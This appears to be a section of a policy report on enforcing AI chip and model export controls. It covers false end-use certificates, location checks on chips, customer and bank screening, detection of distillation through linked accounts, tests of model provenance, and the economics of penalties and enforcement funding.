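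Real checks fall between these extremes. An experienced licensing official may notice a suspicious address that a bank clerk misses on the same form. But a front company prepares its papers with these readers in mind, so the claims that pass a first reading are likely to be the better-prepared ones.

The rifle sales to Mexico came close to the worst case. Each export needed one licence from Germany's economics ministry and another from BAFA, the country's export-control office. In several deals, both offices relied on the same false declaration. For a shipment of 370 rifles, BAFA never saw the declaration and granted its licence because the ministry had already granted one.

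That second licence even made prosecution harder. The courts acquitted both defendants over the shipment because the false list could not have deceived BAFA.

It is better to judge an extra document by where its information came from. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing export papers with carriers' tracking data and warehouses' receiving records. A carrier usually has little stake in who uses the servers, so its records can contradict a certificate when another letter from Kestrel would not. Warehouse records are less useful if the people behind the scheme own the warehouse.

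Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) recommends that companies disclose their real owners at every level of the chain of AI resellers and business customers. This could help a great deal if someone checks the disclosures against company registers and bank records. If each reseller only collects a signed form from the next company, the requirement could add paperwork without exposing false claims.

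### Certificates for model weights and hosted access

An inspector can at least match chips' serial numbers to an inventory and notice missing servers, which is why the people behind the alleged Super Micro scheme needed replicas. This check doesn't work for model weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

A similar problem arises when a licence ends. Alder can ask for rented servers back and count them. A customer that has held model weights can return a hard drive and certify that it has deleted every other copy, but it cannot prove that it has done so. Even if Alder sent an engineer to Santiago to watch someone delete the files, the engineer could not check whether there was another copy on a drive in Shenzhen.

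FinFisher's FinSpy software was easier to trace than model weights would be, because its users had to put it on other people's phones, where experts could obtain a sample and estimate when it was made. A barred recipient of model weights can run the model on its own computers without giving the files to any outsider. The model's answers might raise suspicion if the recipient offers it to the public, but a laboratory that uses it privately avoids that risk.

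Customers with hosted access rarely sign an end-use certificate. Instead, they accept terms of service, which serve much the same purpose, and a provider may have millions of these promises on file. If the holders of the roughly 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June 2026 all accepted the terms, their promises were worthless.

A customer that resells its access to a model breaks the promise it made in its end-use certificate, without having to ship anything. If the certificate lists the customer's location as Singapore, that remains correct even if every query comes from Shenzhen.

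In other cases, nobody has to lie. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba each had a subsidiary in Singapore that got AI services from OpenAI or Google, according to a Financial Times report that the Atlantic Council cites. The Pentagon has put all three groups on a list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. The list restricts the Pentagon's purchases but does not forbid American companies from selling to the listed companies.

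The two providers rely on promises about use instead. Google says it allows services in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that prohibit distillation. OpenAI says it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended developers affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

A customer that has been cut off may return under another name. The Atlantic Council's study of spyware vendors from 1992 to 2024 found that they set up subsidiaries abroad to get around restrictions at home. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European buyers. A newly registered company has no record of breaking promises, and its director can sign a new certificate immediately.

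### What a false certificate is good for

A certificate can still be useful after it has failed to prevent a sale. It ties a specific claim to a name and a date, which makes it harder for the signatory to plead a misunderstanding. It also gives investigators an address to visit and a person to question. Some people who would forward a crate without asking what is in it will hesitate to sign a false statement about it.

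A false statement may be a crime even in a country that does not enforce the export control. Singapore does not consider itself legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but in February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about who would use their servers. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

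Prosecutors put the transactions at $390 million. The alleged offence, lying to the supplier, carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors would not need to prove that the servers reached China to win a conviction. The court adjourned the case more than once during 2025. The charges are allegations and do not by themselves establish that anyone smuggled chips to China.

A false certificate can also be expensive for the seller. The German courts took Heckler & Koch's revenue from the sales without deducting the cost of making the weapons. The BGH held that a company can lose this money even if its directors acted in good faith, which gives directors a reason to question certificates from their own sales staff as well as from strangers.

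But the case was slow. The first rifles left Germany in May 2006, the trial court gave its verdict in 2019, and the last appeal ended in 2024. By 2019 it was too late to punish the sales manager for the first deliveries, although the court could still take the money. A rifle works for decades, but an AI model may be out of date within a year, so a barred recipient could get the full benefit of one long before a judge reads the certificate.

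The person who signed may also believe the form is true. Kestrel's director could be a local accountant who receives a monthly fee and has never heard of the group in Shenzhen.

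## How are disguised routes detected?

A false end-use certificate is usually discovered when someone compares it with evidence that the signatory did not produce. That evidence may show where the chips are, who the customer is or what the computing power is used for, but establishing one of these reveals little about the others. For example, a chip can be in the building the customer named and still be used for a barred recipient's work.

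Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways to check AI chip exports, all of which they think the United States could introduce within about a year. BIS could carry out some of the checks, and exporters or independent auditors could do the rest. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, but it has no scheme for this yet.

| Establishes | Method | What the checker examines | Who performs it | Rating | Main limit |
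|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Export document checks | Licences, invoices and shipping records for a random sample of chips | BIS, auditor or exporter | Low | Forged papers |
| Location | On-site inspections | Chips, serial numbers and inventories | BIS or auditor | High | Cost and staff time |
| Location | Remote video inspections | Live pictures from fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Medium | Staged or synthetic video |
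| Location | Auditor-directed walkthroughs | Live pictures from a camera that staff carry | BIS or auditor | Medium | Staged or synthetic video |
| Location | Random return requests | Particular chips, which the owner must send in at short notice | BIS or auditor | High | Needs a register of chips and trained staff |
| Location | Delay-based checks | The time a chip takes to answer a server | Chip makers, with exporters or users | High | Chips must be running and online |
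| User | Enhanced customer checks | Owners, directors and government lists | Exporter, auditor or screening platform | Medium | Incomplete company data |
| User | Audits of customer checks | The exporter's files on its customers | Auditor, then BIS | Medium | Exporters may leave customers out |
| Use | Line-of-business cross-checks | The declared use and public business records | Auditor | Low | Front companies with a plausible business |
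| Use | Audits of computing capacity | Allocation logs, bills and usage figures | Cloud provider, reporting to BIS or an auditor | Medium | Customers may use several providers |

A high rating means a method would be hard to evade even for a state-backed organisation. A sophisticated evader could get past a medium-rated method, and a moderately resourced evader acting alone could defeat a low-rated one. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. They rated some methods as if the necessary supporting systems already existed. For example, they gave return requests a high rating, although BIS would first have to set up a register of chip ownership.

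### Timing a chip's reply

Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that they can use to prove their identity. In a delay-based check, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the landmark verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply reaches the landmark 10 milliseconds after the landmark sends a signal, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A cautious checker would instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. That increases the maximum distance to 1,500 kilometres.

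Suppose a company says it keeps its chips in Singapore, and a landmark server there times their replies. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back through fibre, and about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A properly signed reply after 10 milliseconds therefore can't have come from a chip in Shenzhen. A reply after 40 milliseconds could have come from Shenzhen or from a nearby building over a congested network, so it doesn't prove that the chip is far away.

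A fast reply can show that a chip has not been diverted, but a slow one is only a reason to try again, use another landmark or send somebody to look. The landmark's location also matters. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule China out. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion. They cite estimates of between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks and less than $1 million for the software on the chips, which is very little compared with the profits of the large chip makers.

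A rudimentary version of location checking already works on Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

Delay-based checks can't locate a chip that is switched off in a crate. The shipments in Operation Gatekeeper left American warehouses before the chips were switched on, so a landmark could at most have shown later that they never responded. Avellar and Grunewald also accept that a capable adversary could interfere with the timing or the landmarks, so their high rating seems a little generous.

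### Visiting the data centre, or asking for a chip back

During an inspection, officials or auditors compare the machines in the building with a list the company supplied in advance. They pick chips at random and check their serial numbers against inventories and shipping logs. Even without an exact list, an inspector can notice that a building is far too small to hold the chips that should be there.

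In the alleged Super Micro scheme, one defendant allegedly tried to fool inspectors by staging replicas with copied serial-number stickers and posing as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check the identity of everyone who shows them round, look for signs of tampering on the labels and confirm that the equipment works. Switching on one of the Super Micro replicas should have been enough to expose it, since they allegedly didn't work at all. A running chip can also identify itself with its secret key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

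Inspecting a server room by video is cheaper than travelling to it, but video is easier to fake because AI can now generate convincing live footage. With fixed cameras, the auditor can check a digital certificate in each camera, and each camera can film another. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code.

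Nuclear inspectors have used cameras for years, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The comparison with chips is imperfect, because an inspector looking for diverted chips can learn from what is missing. If a hall should contain 200 chips and contains only 50, the inspector knows that 150 are unaccounted for.

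A return request lets BIS check for missing chips without a visit. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Suppose that 10 per cent of a company's 2,000 chips have disappeared. If BIS asks for 30 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about 96 per cent (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1 per cent have disappeared, the chance falls to 26 per cent, so random requests are much better at detecting large diversions than small ones.

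Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be light because data centres already replace chips that fail. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about nine in every 2,000 needed replacing each year. A request for 30 chips would be more than three times that number. The burden would still be modest, and BIS could lend replacement chips, but it would exceed routine maintenance.

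### Searching for the real customer

Exporters already check their customers, mostly by collecting documents. They ask for the company's name, address, incorporation date and accounts, and sometimes compare the answers with a business register. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also identify the customer's parent companies, the people who ultimately own it and their percentage stakes, its directors, and the addresses where the chips will run.

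Software would then compare all these names with the Entity List and other government lists, and search corporate filings for links to listed organisations. These links can exist even when a company is not on any list itself. For example, a new company in Santiago may share a director or an address with a listed firm in Shenzhen.

An ownership search can find only the links that appear in the records it uses. A platform that uses only shareholder registers would probably have missed the Shenzhen company apparently behind Fortune Global, the Hong Kong buyer in the Gatekeeper case. Ownership also doesn't always show who controls a company, and a search before the sale won't show what the customer does afterwards.

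Finding out who owns an American company is hardly easier. In August 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) stopped requiring US companies to report their real owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Exporters could never search those reports freely, but investigators could have used them. Losing them matters for detection because the false customer in Gatekeeper was a shell company in Houston.

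An exporter that wants the sale may deliberately check its customers poorly, so Avellar and Grunewald propose having accredited auditors review those checks. BIS could then compare the reports with its own licence and shipment records, and a computer could flag any large buyer for whom the exporter had filed nothing. The comparison matters because an auditor who sees only the files an exporter hands over can't find a customer it left out.

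### The warning signs BIS published

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists 11 warning signs and seven checks to make, mostly on new customers. It applies to buyers inside the United States as well as abroad, so it is relevant to cases like the one in Houston.

BIS tells sellers to be wary of a customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or whose purchases rose sharply afterwards. A large order is also suspicious if its destination is a home, a virtual office, a law firm or a building that the customer shares with a listed company. Other warning signs are that the customer won't disclose its headquarters or ultimate parent, or has almost no presence online.

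The remaining signs mostly concern whether the stated recipient could use the chips. A freight forwarder doesn't normally need AI servers, and a data centre needs enough electricity, cooling and space to run them. Kestrel, the hypothetical Chilean front company, ordered 64 eight-chip H100 servers. Each can draw about 10 kilowatts, so Kestrel would need roughly 650 kilowatts before cooling. Alder could ask to see the electricity contract. BIS recommends getting written confirmation from the data centre, preferably backed by a site visit or an independent auditor.

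BIS also asks for extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more. At 10 kilowatts per server, that is enough power for about 8,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer allowing for cooling. The licence requirement of November 2026 starts at roughly 760 H100s. A seller that scrutinised only sites of 10 megawatts or more would therefore miss many that can supply enough computing power to need a licence.

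Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes prosecutions that show some of the signs. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals over ALX Solutions, a California company formed 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question. They allegedly named freight forwarders as the final recipients, and the company failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. That November, prosecutors charged four people who had allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry.

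A seller could have spotted either problem in a few minutes, if the allegations are right. But investigators found these cases, and careless smugglers are presumably easier to find. The cases therefore don't reveal how many disguised buyers show none of the signs, or how many honest buyers show one. Every AI company founded since late 2022, including a great many ordinary start-ups, lacks a history of buying chips before the controls.

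### Bank reports and trade records

A bank can sometimes see a connection that the chip seller can't. In Gatekeeper, for example, Lenovo couldn't see that its customer had received money from China. US financial institutions must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, which can share the reports with BIS.

Morrison Foerster tells banks to look for payments from a company that has no apparent connection to the listed recipient of the goods. In the ALX case, about $1 million allegedly came from a company in China rather than from any of the stated users in Singapore and Malaysia. A new company that starts moving large sums across borders soon after a rule change is also a warning sign.

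The best public figures concern Russia rather than AI chips. FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* covers 333 reports of suspected evasion of export controls on Russia, filed between June 2022 and July 2023. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. This total includes attempted payments and may count some activity more than once, because filers can amend or continue earlier reports.

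In one report, companies in Russia had been paying an American manufacturer of parts for moving fluids until October 2022, when a company in Central Asia began paying instead. Neither set of payments proves anything alone, but the timing suggests that the Central Asian company may have taken over the Russian orders. In another case, money sent for a Russian "ecological center" turned out to come from the Hong Kong subsidiary of a Chinese firm that BIS had put on the Entity List for helping Russia monitor submarines.

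FinCEN credits such reports from banks with leading to new investigations, seizures of goods and additions to the Entity List. It doesn't say how many of the 333 reports turned out to involve a violation, so nobody outside the government can work out how often the banks were right. The banks often had to use invoices, shipping papers or the customer's line of business to infer what the goods were.

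FinCEN and BIS have since asked banks to watch for export-control evasion on behalf of other hostile states, which would include purchases of advanced technology for China. No comparable study of AI chips appears to exist. The study on Russia is the only one listed under export-control evasion in FinCEN's *Financial Trend Analyses*.

Investigators can also compare trade records. If Alder sells 64 servers to Kestrel, the invoice should match the export filing, and the air waybill should show a load of roughly eight tonnes. The carrier's tracking should end in Chile, where a warehouse should have recorded the same number of boxes. If the pallets leave for Hong Kong two days later, or the filing lists the servers as cheap adapters, an investigator has reason to ask questions.

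Export filings are open to BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs but not to the public, so journalists and private researchers usually work from less complete data. Even officials may be unable to trace an item past the first foreign buyer. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to barred customers. Such checks would be useful, but most of the schemes that prosecutors have described put at least one other company between the seller and the barred customer.

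### What is the computing power doing?

The cheapest way to check a customer's declared purpose is to compare it, and the size of the order, with what business registers, annual reports and other public documents show about the customer's business. A small biology laboratory that wants an unusually large amount of computing power would stand out, and Janford Realtor should have stood out too. Avellar and Grunewald give this method a low rating because an evader can set up or buy a company whose business would justify the order. They think it is best suited to places where the risk of diversion is low, or to suppliers that combine it with other checks.

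In an audit of computing capacity, the cloud provider calculates how much computation the customer received by multiplying each chip's top speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. Suppose a customer uses 800 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, which is about 10^15 operations a second each. The total is 800 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

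The 40 per cent utilisation figure is often the least reliable number in this calculation. A provider that can't measure use has to assume a figure or infer it from electricity consumption, and guessing 20 per cent instead would halve the total. The licence requirement of November 2026 avoids this problem by counting the capacity a customer receives. The same 800 chips are over the limit even if they sit idle, so the auditor mainly has to count them correctly.

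An auditor can compare a provider's usage report with its customers' bills. If customers paid for a million chip-hours last quarter and the report accounts for only 700,000, the report leaves out 300,000 chip-hours that someone paid for. This check is much more informative than rereading a declaration, because a provider that hides a customer must also hide the customer's payments. It doesn't help when a customer divides its work between providers that each keep honest records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning information, as American banks do to detect fraud.

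To identify what kind of work chips are doing, researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from power draw, network traffic and chip utilisation. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such classifiers have reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs.

That figure comes from a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who try to mislead them. A single accuracy figure can also make a detector look better than it is. If 95 per cent of jobs on a cluster were something other than AI training, a program that always answered "not training" would be 95 per cent accurate but would never detect training. Judging a detector requires separate figures for how many real cases it catches and how many innocent ones it flags.

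Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for monitoring by electricity use. A steady heavy load may come from AI training, a climate simulation or a financial model. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That would be 1.5 per cent of the load in a 10-megawatt data centre, so the building's electricity meter alone would be a poor way to detect it.

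A more direct method is to have the chip count its own operations. The H100 already has counters that engineers use for debugging, but the chip's owner can interfere with them. A tamper-resistant version would take 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread.

### Why most alarms are false

When disguised customers are rare, even a good test flags mostly honest ones. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is disguised, and a test flags 90 per cent of disguised customers and 2 per cent of honest ones. Among 100,000 customers, the test would flag 90 of the 100 disguised customers and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged customers would be disguised.

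The test still narrows the search from 100,000 customers to 2,088. If those customers are put through a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 81 disguised customers and about 40 honest ones remain. About two-thirds of the remaining alarms are real, but the two tests have missed 19 of the original 100 disguised customers.

Choosing whom to test can help just as much. Among new companies that place very large orders and have no visible AI business, perhaps one in 20 is disguised. Of 1,000 such companies, the first test alone would flag 45 of the 50 disguised ones and 19 honest ones, so 70 per cent of the flagged companies would be disguised. This is a good reason to combine BIS's warning signs. The lack of a purchase history is very weak evidence by itself, but it means more if the buyer also gives a virtual office as its delivery address and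 gets its money from an unrelated company.

These rates are invented, because Avellar and Grunewald give no measured ones for their ten methods. How many false alarms a supplier can tolerate also depends on how it responds to them. A few phone calls and a week's delay are reasonable for an order worth $10 million. But a company with ten million users of a hosted model can't telephone the 200,000 whom a 2 per cent error rate would flag, and if it closes their accounts automatically, it will cut off many honest people.

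### How providers link accounts

Providers of hosted models look for groups of linked accounts. Two accounts may, for instance, share a payment card or an identity document, or send similar requests at the same times. A single link is weak evidence, since colleagues share company cards and students often send the same homework question. Several different links between the same accounts are harder to explain by chance.

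Similarities between accounts have to be very unlikely to occur by chance to suggest a disguised route, because a large provider compares so many accounts. One million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If a combination of similarities occurred by chance in only one of every 100,000 unrelated pairs, the provider would find about five million coincidental matches. It therefore needs rarer similarities, or groups of hundreds of accounts that all resemble one another.

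In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also compared the timing of the activity it attributed to MiniMax with that company's public product plans. Other companies sometimes confirmed seeing the same actors on their own systems, which is valuable because they work from different records.

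These kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A shared card can show that one organisation runs 50 accounts, but that organisation may be a reseller with hundreds of customers. Identifying the laboratory at the end of the route is a harder inference than grouping the accounts, and Anthropic needed evidence that pointed to particular people or products to make it.

Anthropic has published no error rates for either step. In October it reported a reduction in distillation, but that figure measures the amount of data collected, not how often Anthropic blamed the right account. It would not count honest customers whose accounts Anthropic closed by mistake.

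### Can a model's origin be proved?

A developer that suspects somebody has copied its weights can compare them directly with the suspect model's weights if it can obtain the files. Models trained separately from different random starting values end up with almost unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. A copy that has had some further training usually remains very close to the original.

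Across a million unrelated parameters, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.001, which is one divided by the square root of a million. A correlation of 0.1 would be a hundred times larger. Real parameters aren't fully independent, so a careful tester would also compare many pairs of models with known histories to see how high the correlation gets by chance.

A close match between two models shows that they share an origin, but it does not prove theft, because two companies may both have started from the same open-weight model, as its licence allows. A developer also needs the suspect model's files to make the comparison. These are easy to get if someone has published them, but close to impossible to get if a laboratory keeps them on its own machines.

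Without the files, the developer can only query the model and fingerprint its answers, as Zhang and colleagues did in their audit of resold access. If the 96 per cent accuracy of their trial run held for the 24 products they bought, about one result would be wrong, far too few to explain the 11 failures. But their test was designed to identify which model was answering, so it would need separate validation before anyone used it to decide whether one model descends from another.

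Distillation is harder to prove than copying a model's weights. The student model has its own parameters, so comparing them with the teacher's would normally reveal nothing. Similar answers are weak evidence because text written by popular models is widespread online and ends up in other developers' training data. Even a model that introduces itself as Claude may have learned to do so from Claude conversations posted online.

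A developer could get stronger evidence by preparing in advance. Suppose it picks 40 obscure questions, each with two equally natural ways of wording the answer, and tosses a coin for each one to decide which wording the suspected accounts receive. A model that never trained on those answers should match the developer's choice about 20 times. The chance that such a model would match 35 or more times is about one in 1.4 million.

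Such a result would be very good evidence that the model was trained on the answers, but not that the model's maker opened the accounts. A laboratory that bought transcripts from data vendors, as SenseTime allegedly did, could also produce a model that matched all 40 wordings.

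## Do the rules deter evasion, and at what cost?

Catching one evader deters others only if the penalty falls on someone who wants to avoid it. In a chain of companies, the easiest firms to punish are often those that knew least about where the goods were going.

### Who is liable?

In the hypothetical case, Alder, the Californian company, sold 64 servers through Lisbon and Santiago to Kestrel, the front company. Kestrel committed the clearest violation when it shipped the servers to Shenzhen without a licence. Prosecutors could charge its director if he knew the shipment was unlawful, and could charge anyone who helped him plan it with conspiracy.

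Alder would usually escape a penalty, because its own export to Lisbon needed no licence and a company it had never dealt with made the unlawful shipment later. BIS can penalise a company that makes a sale knowing a violation will follow, but not one that neither knew nor had reason to suspect it. Alder would be in a worse position if its own shipment had needed a licence. BIS can impose a civil fine for an unlicensed export without proving knowledge, because exporters are responsible for checking the item, the destination and the buyer before they ship.

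Suppose Alder's salesman hears that Kestrel's building doesn't have the electricity supply to run 64 servers, but ships them anyway. Investigators could use this to show that Alder was aware of a high probability of diversion, which counts as knowledge under the EAR. Without this rule, sellers who asked the fewest questions would face the least legal risk.

Selling through a distributor doesn't always protect a manufacturer either. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian company that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes through third-party distributors to two Chinese firms on the Entity List between 2021 and 2024. BIS still held the manufacturer responsible for 18 violations.

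US export rules bind both a distributor in Lisbon and a reseller in Santiago, and American prosecutors can charge their managers if they knew of a plan to evade the rules. Bringing them to trial is harder, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China and other countries may refuse to extradite someone for breaking an export rule that their own law doesn't contain.

The rules are easier to enforce against established foreign companies because these companies need American suppliers and customers. Exyte, a German engineering company, accepted a $1.5 million penalty for failing to prevent transfers to listed firms, according to IANS's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). A front company with one director and no other business has much less reason to answer BIS's letters.

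### The penalties

A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. As of January 2025, the maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page *Penalties*.

The flat sum matters mainly for small sales. The brush manufacturer's 18 violations could have brought a fine of about $6.7 million, nearly 17 times the value of the brushes. BIS settled for $1.7 million and suspended the payment. For AI servers, the relevant limit is twice the value of the sale, so an unlawful $10 million order can bring a civil fine of up to $20 million.

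In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, $252.5 million for shipments that reached China through South Korea. The fine was the maximum, twice the value of the sales. Such fines are uncommon, and BIS accepts less in most settlements, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. A company can also get a reduction by promptly reporting its own violation, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). These reductions make violations cheaper, but they also encourage companies to disclose some that BIS might never have found.

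BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. The company may then take no part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and others may not deal with it in such transactions. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can issue it without hearing the company first. After certain convictions, the ban can last ten years. Losing export privileges could be worse than the fine for a real distributor of American servers, but the owners of a front company can abandon it and register another.

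David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". IANS reports that he contrasted the flat sum with the limit of about $1.2 million per violation for military exports. Raising the flat sum to that level would not change the maximum fine for an order worth more than $600,000, because twice the order's value is already higher. For large orders of chips, the chance of getting caught probably matters more than the size of the maximum fine.

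### When evasion stops paying

Suppose a smuggler earns $3 million, or 30 per cent, on a $10 million deal if nobody finds out. If BIS detects the deal, the smuggler loses the profit and pays a fine of $20 million, twice the deal's value.

With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the smuggler can expect to make 0.95 × $3 million − 0.05 × $20 million, or $1.85 million. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected result is a loss of $1.6 million. The smuggler breaks even when the chance of detection is 3 ÷ 23, or about 13 per cent, and loses money on average above that.

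The answer depends heavily on what the smuggler really loses:

| What detection costs the smuggler, besides the profit | Evasion stops paying above |
|---|---|
| A fine of twice the deal's value | 13 per cent |
| A fine equal to the deal's value | 23 per cent |
| Seizure of the goods, which cost 70 per cent of the deal's value, but no fine | 30 per cent |
| A fine of half the deal's value | 37.5 per cent |
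| Nothing | Never |

The last row describes a front company that has already delivered the goods and been paid. It is judgement-proof, meaning it has no assets to seize, so a BIS fine of any size would cost its owners nothing.

Someone who isn't deterred by a fine on a shell company may still be unwilling to risk ten years in federal prison for $3 million. But the threat of prison mostly deters people who live in the United States or travel to countries that would extradite them.

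Penalties deter smugglers less when a state backs them. A government that wants the chips for its military can cover the smuggler's losses, and may value the chips at far more than their price. Buyers without state backing can also pay more. If the chance of detection rose to 20 per cent, evasion would be profitable again for any smuggler who could charge a margin above 50 per cent. Better enforcement may therefore at first raise the price of smuggled chips rather than end smuggling.

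Repeated deals are riskier if discovering one exposes the rest. Ten $10 million deals, each with a 5 per cent chance of detection, would bring a total expected profit of $18.5 million if investigators could punish only the deals they caught. If catching any one led them to the records of all ten, the chance of discovery would be 40 per cent and the expected result would be a loss of about $62 million. The time limit for penalties therefore has some importance, since old deals eventually can no longer be punished. *More Guards, No Guides*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, reports that BIS supports raising the limit from five years to ten.

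Nobody knows the real chance of detection. The Gatekeeper and Super Micro cases account for between 4 and 18 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power. The lower figure counts only the servers that prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025, and the higher one counts everything Company-1 bought. The 13 per cent threshold lies inside that range, so we can't tell from these cases whether chip smuggling pays on average, though it clearly pays often enough for people to try.

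### More money for BIS

More investigators should raise the chance of detection. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. That would be $215 million, or 91.5 per cent, more than the year before.

Most of the increase would go to enforcement, whose funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reported. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) describes a plan to hire 290 agents and 23 support specialists for nearly $152 million.

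Congress has not yet approved the money. The House bill would give BIS the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*), and the Senate bill would give it $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). A stopgap measure funds the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). On 8 December House appropriators proposed another, to last until 19 March 2027 (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). Stopgaps usually hold agencies close to the previous year's funding, so BIS may go half the fiscal year without most of its new agents.

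Lutnick told the House that fines would cover the cost of the agents, and figures from Peters seem to support him. In fiscal 2025, BIS's enforcement arm cost $87 million, and its cases produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures, and $5 million in restitution.

Those totals don't show how much an extra agent would bring in. A single settlement can make up most of a year's total, and the Applied Materials fine alone exceeded all of the previous year's penalties. Large fines also come from companies with the money to pay them, which front companies at the end of a chain rarely have. Revenue is also a poor measure of deterrence, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect no fines.

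Enforcement probably depends on relations with Beijing as well as on money. BIS added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed and six others. By July 2026 the gap was already the longest since 2008, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Adding a name to the list costs far less than hiring 290 agents, so the delay probably had more to do with those relations than with staff.

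### Bills on chip location and whistleblowers

The Chip Security Act would make diverted chips easier to find. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on exported covered chips within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism could be location signals sent by the chip or periodic audits at the customer's site.

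Rehman, who notes that she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Her criticism of the wording is fair, though Commerce could still choose surprise visits or location signals when it writes the rules. Announced visits would raise the chance of detection much less than regular signals from the chips would.

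In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but it fits Nvidia's work on location checks for its newer chips.

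The bill was one of three that negotiators considered adding to Congress's annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December to include three chip bills. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defence bill's text appeared on 8 December with three chip measures, and that the House could vote within days.

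A statutory ban would let investigators treat any recent Blackwell chip in China as suspect without first checking whether BIS had licensed it. But it would also give buyers who had hoped for a licence more reason to pay a smuggler.

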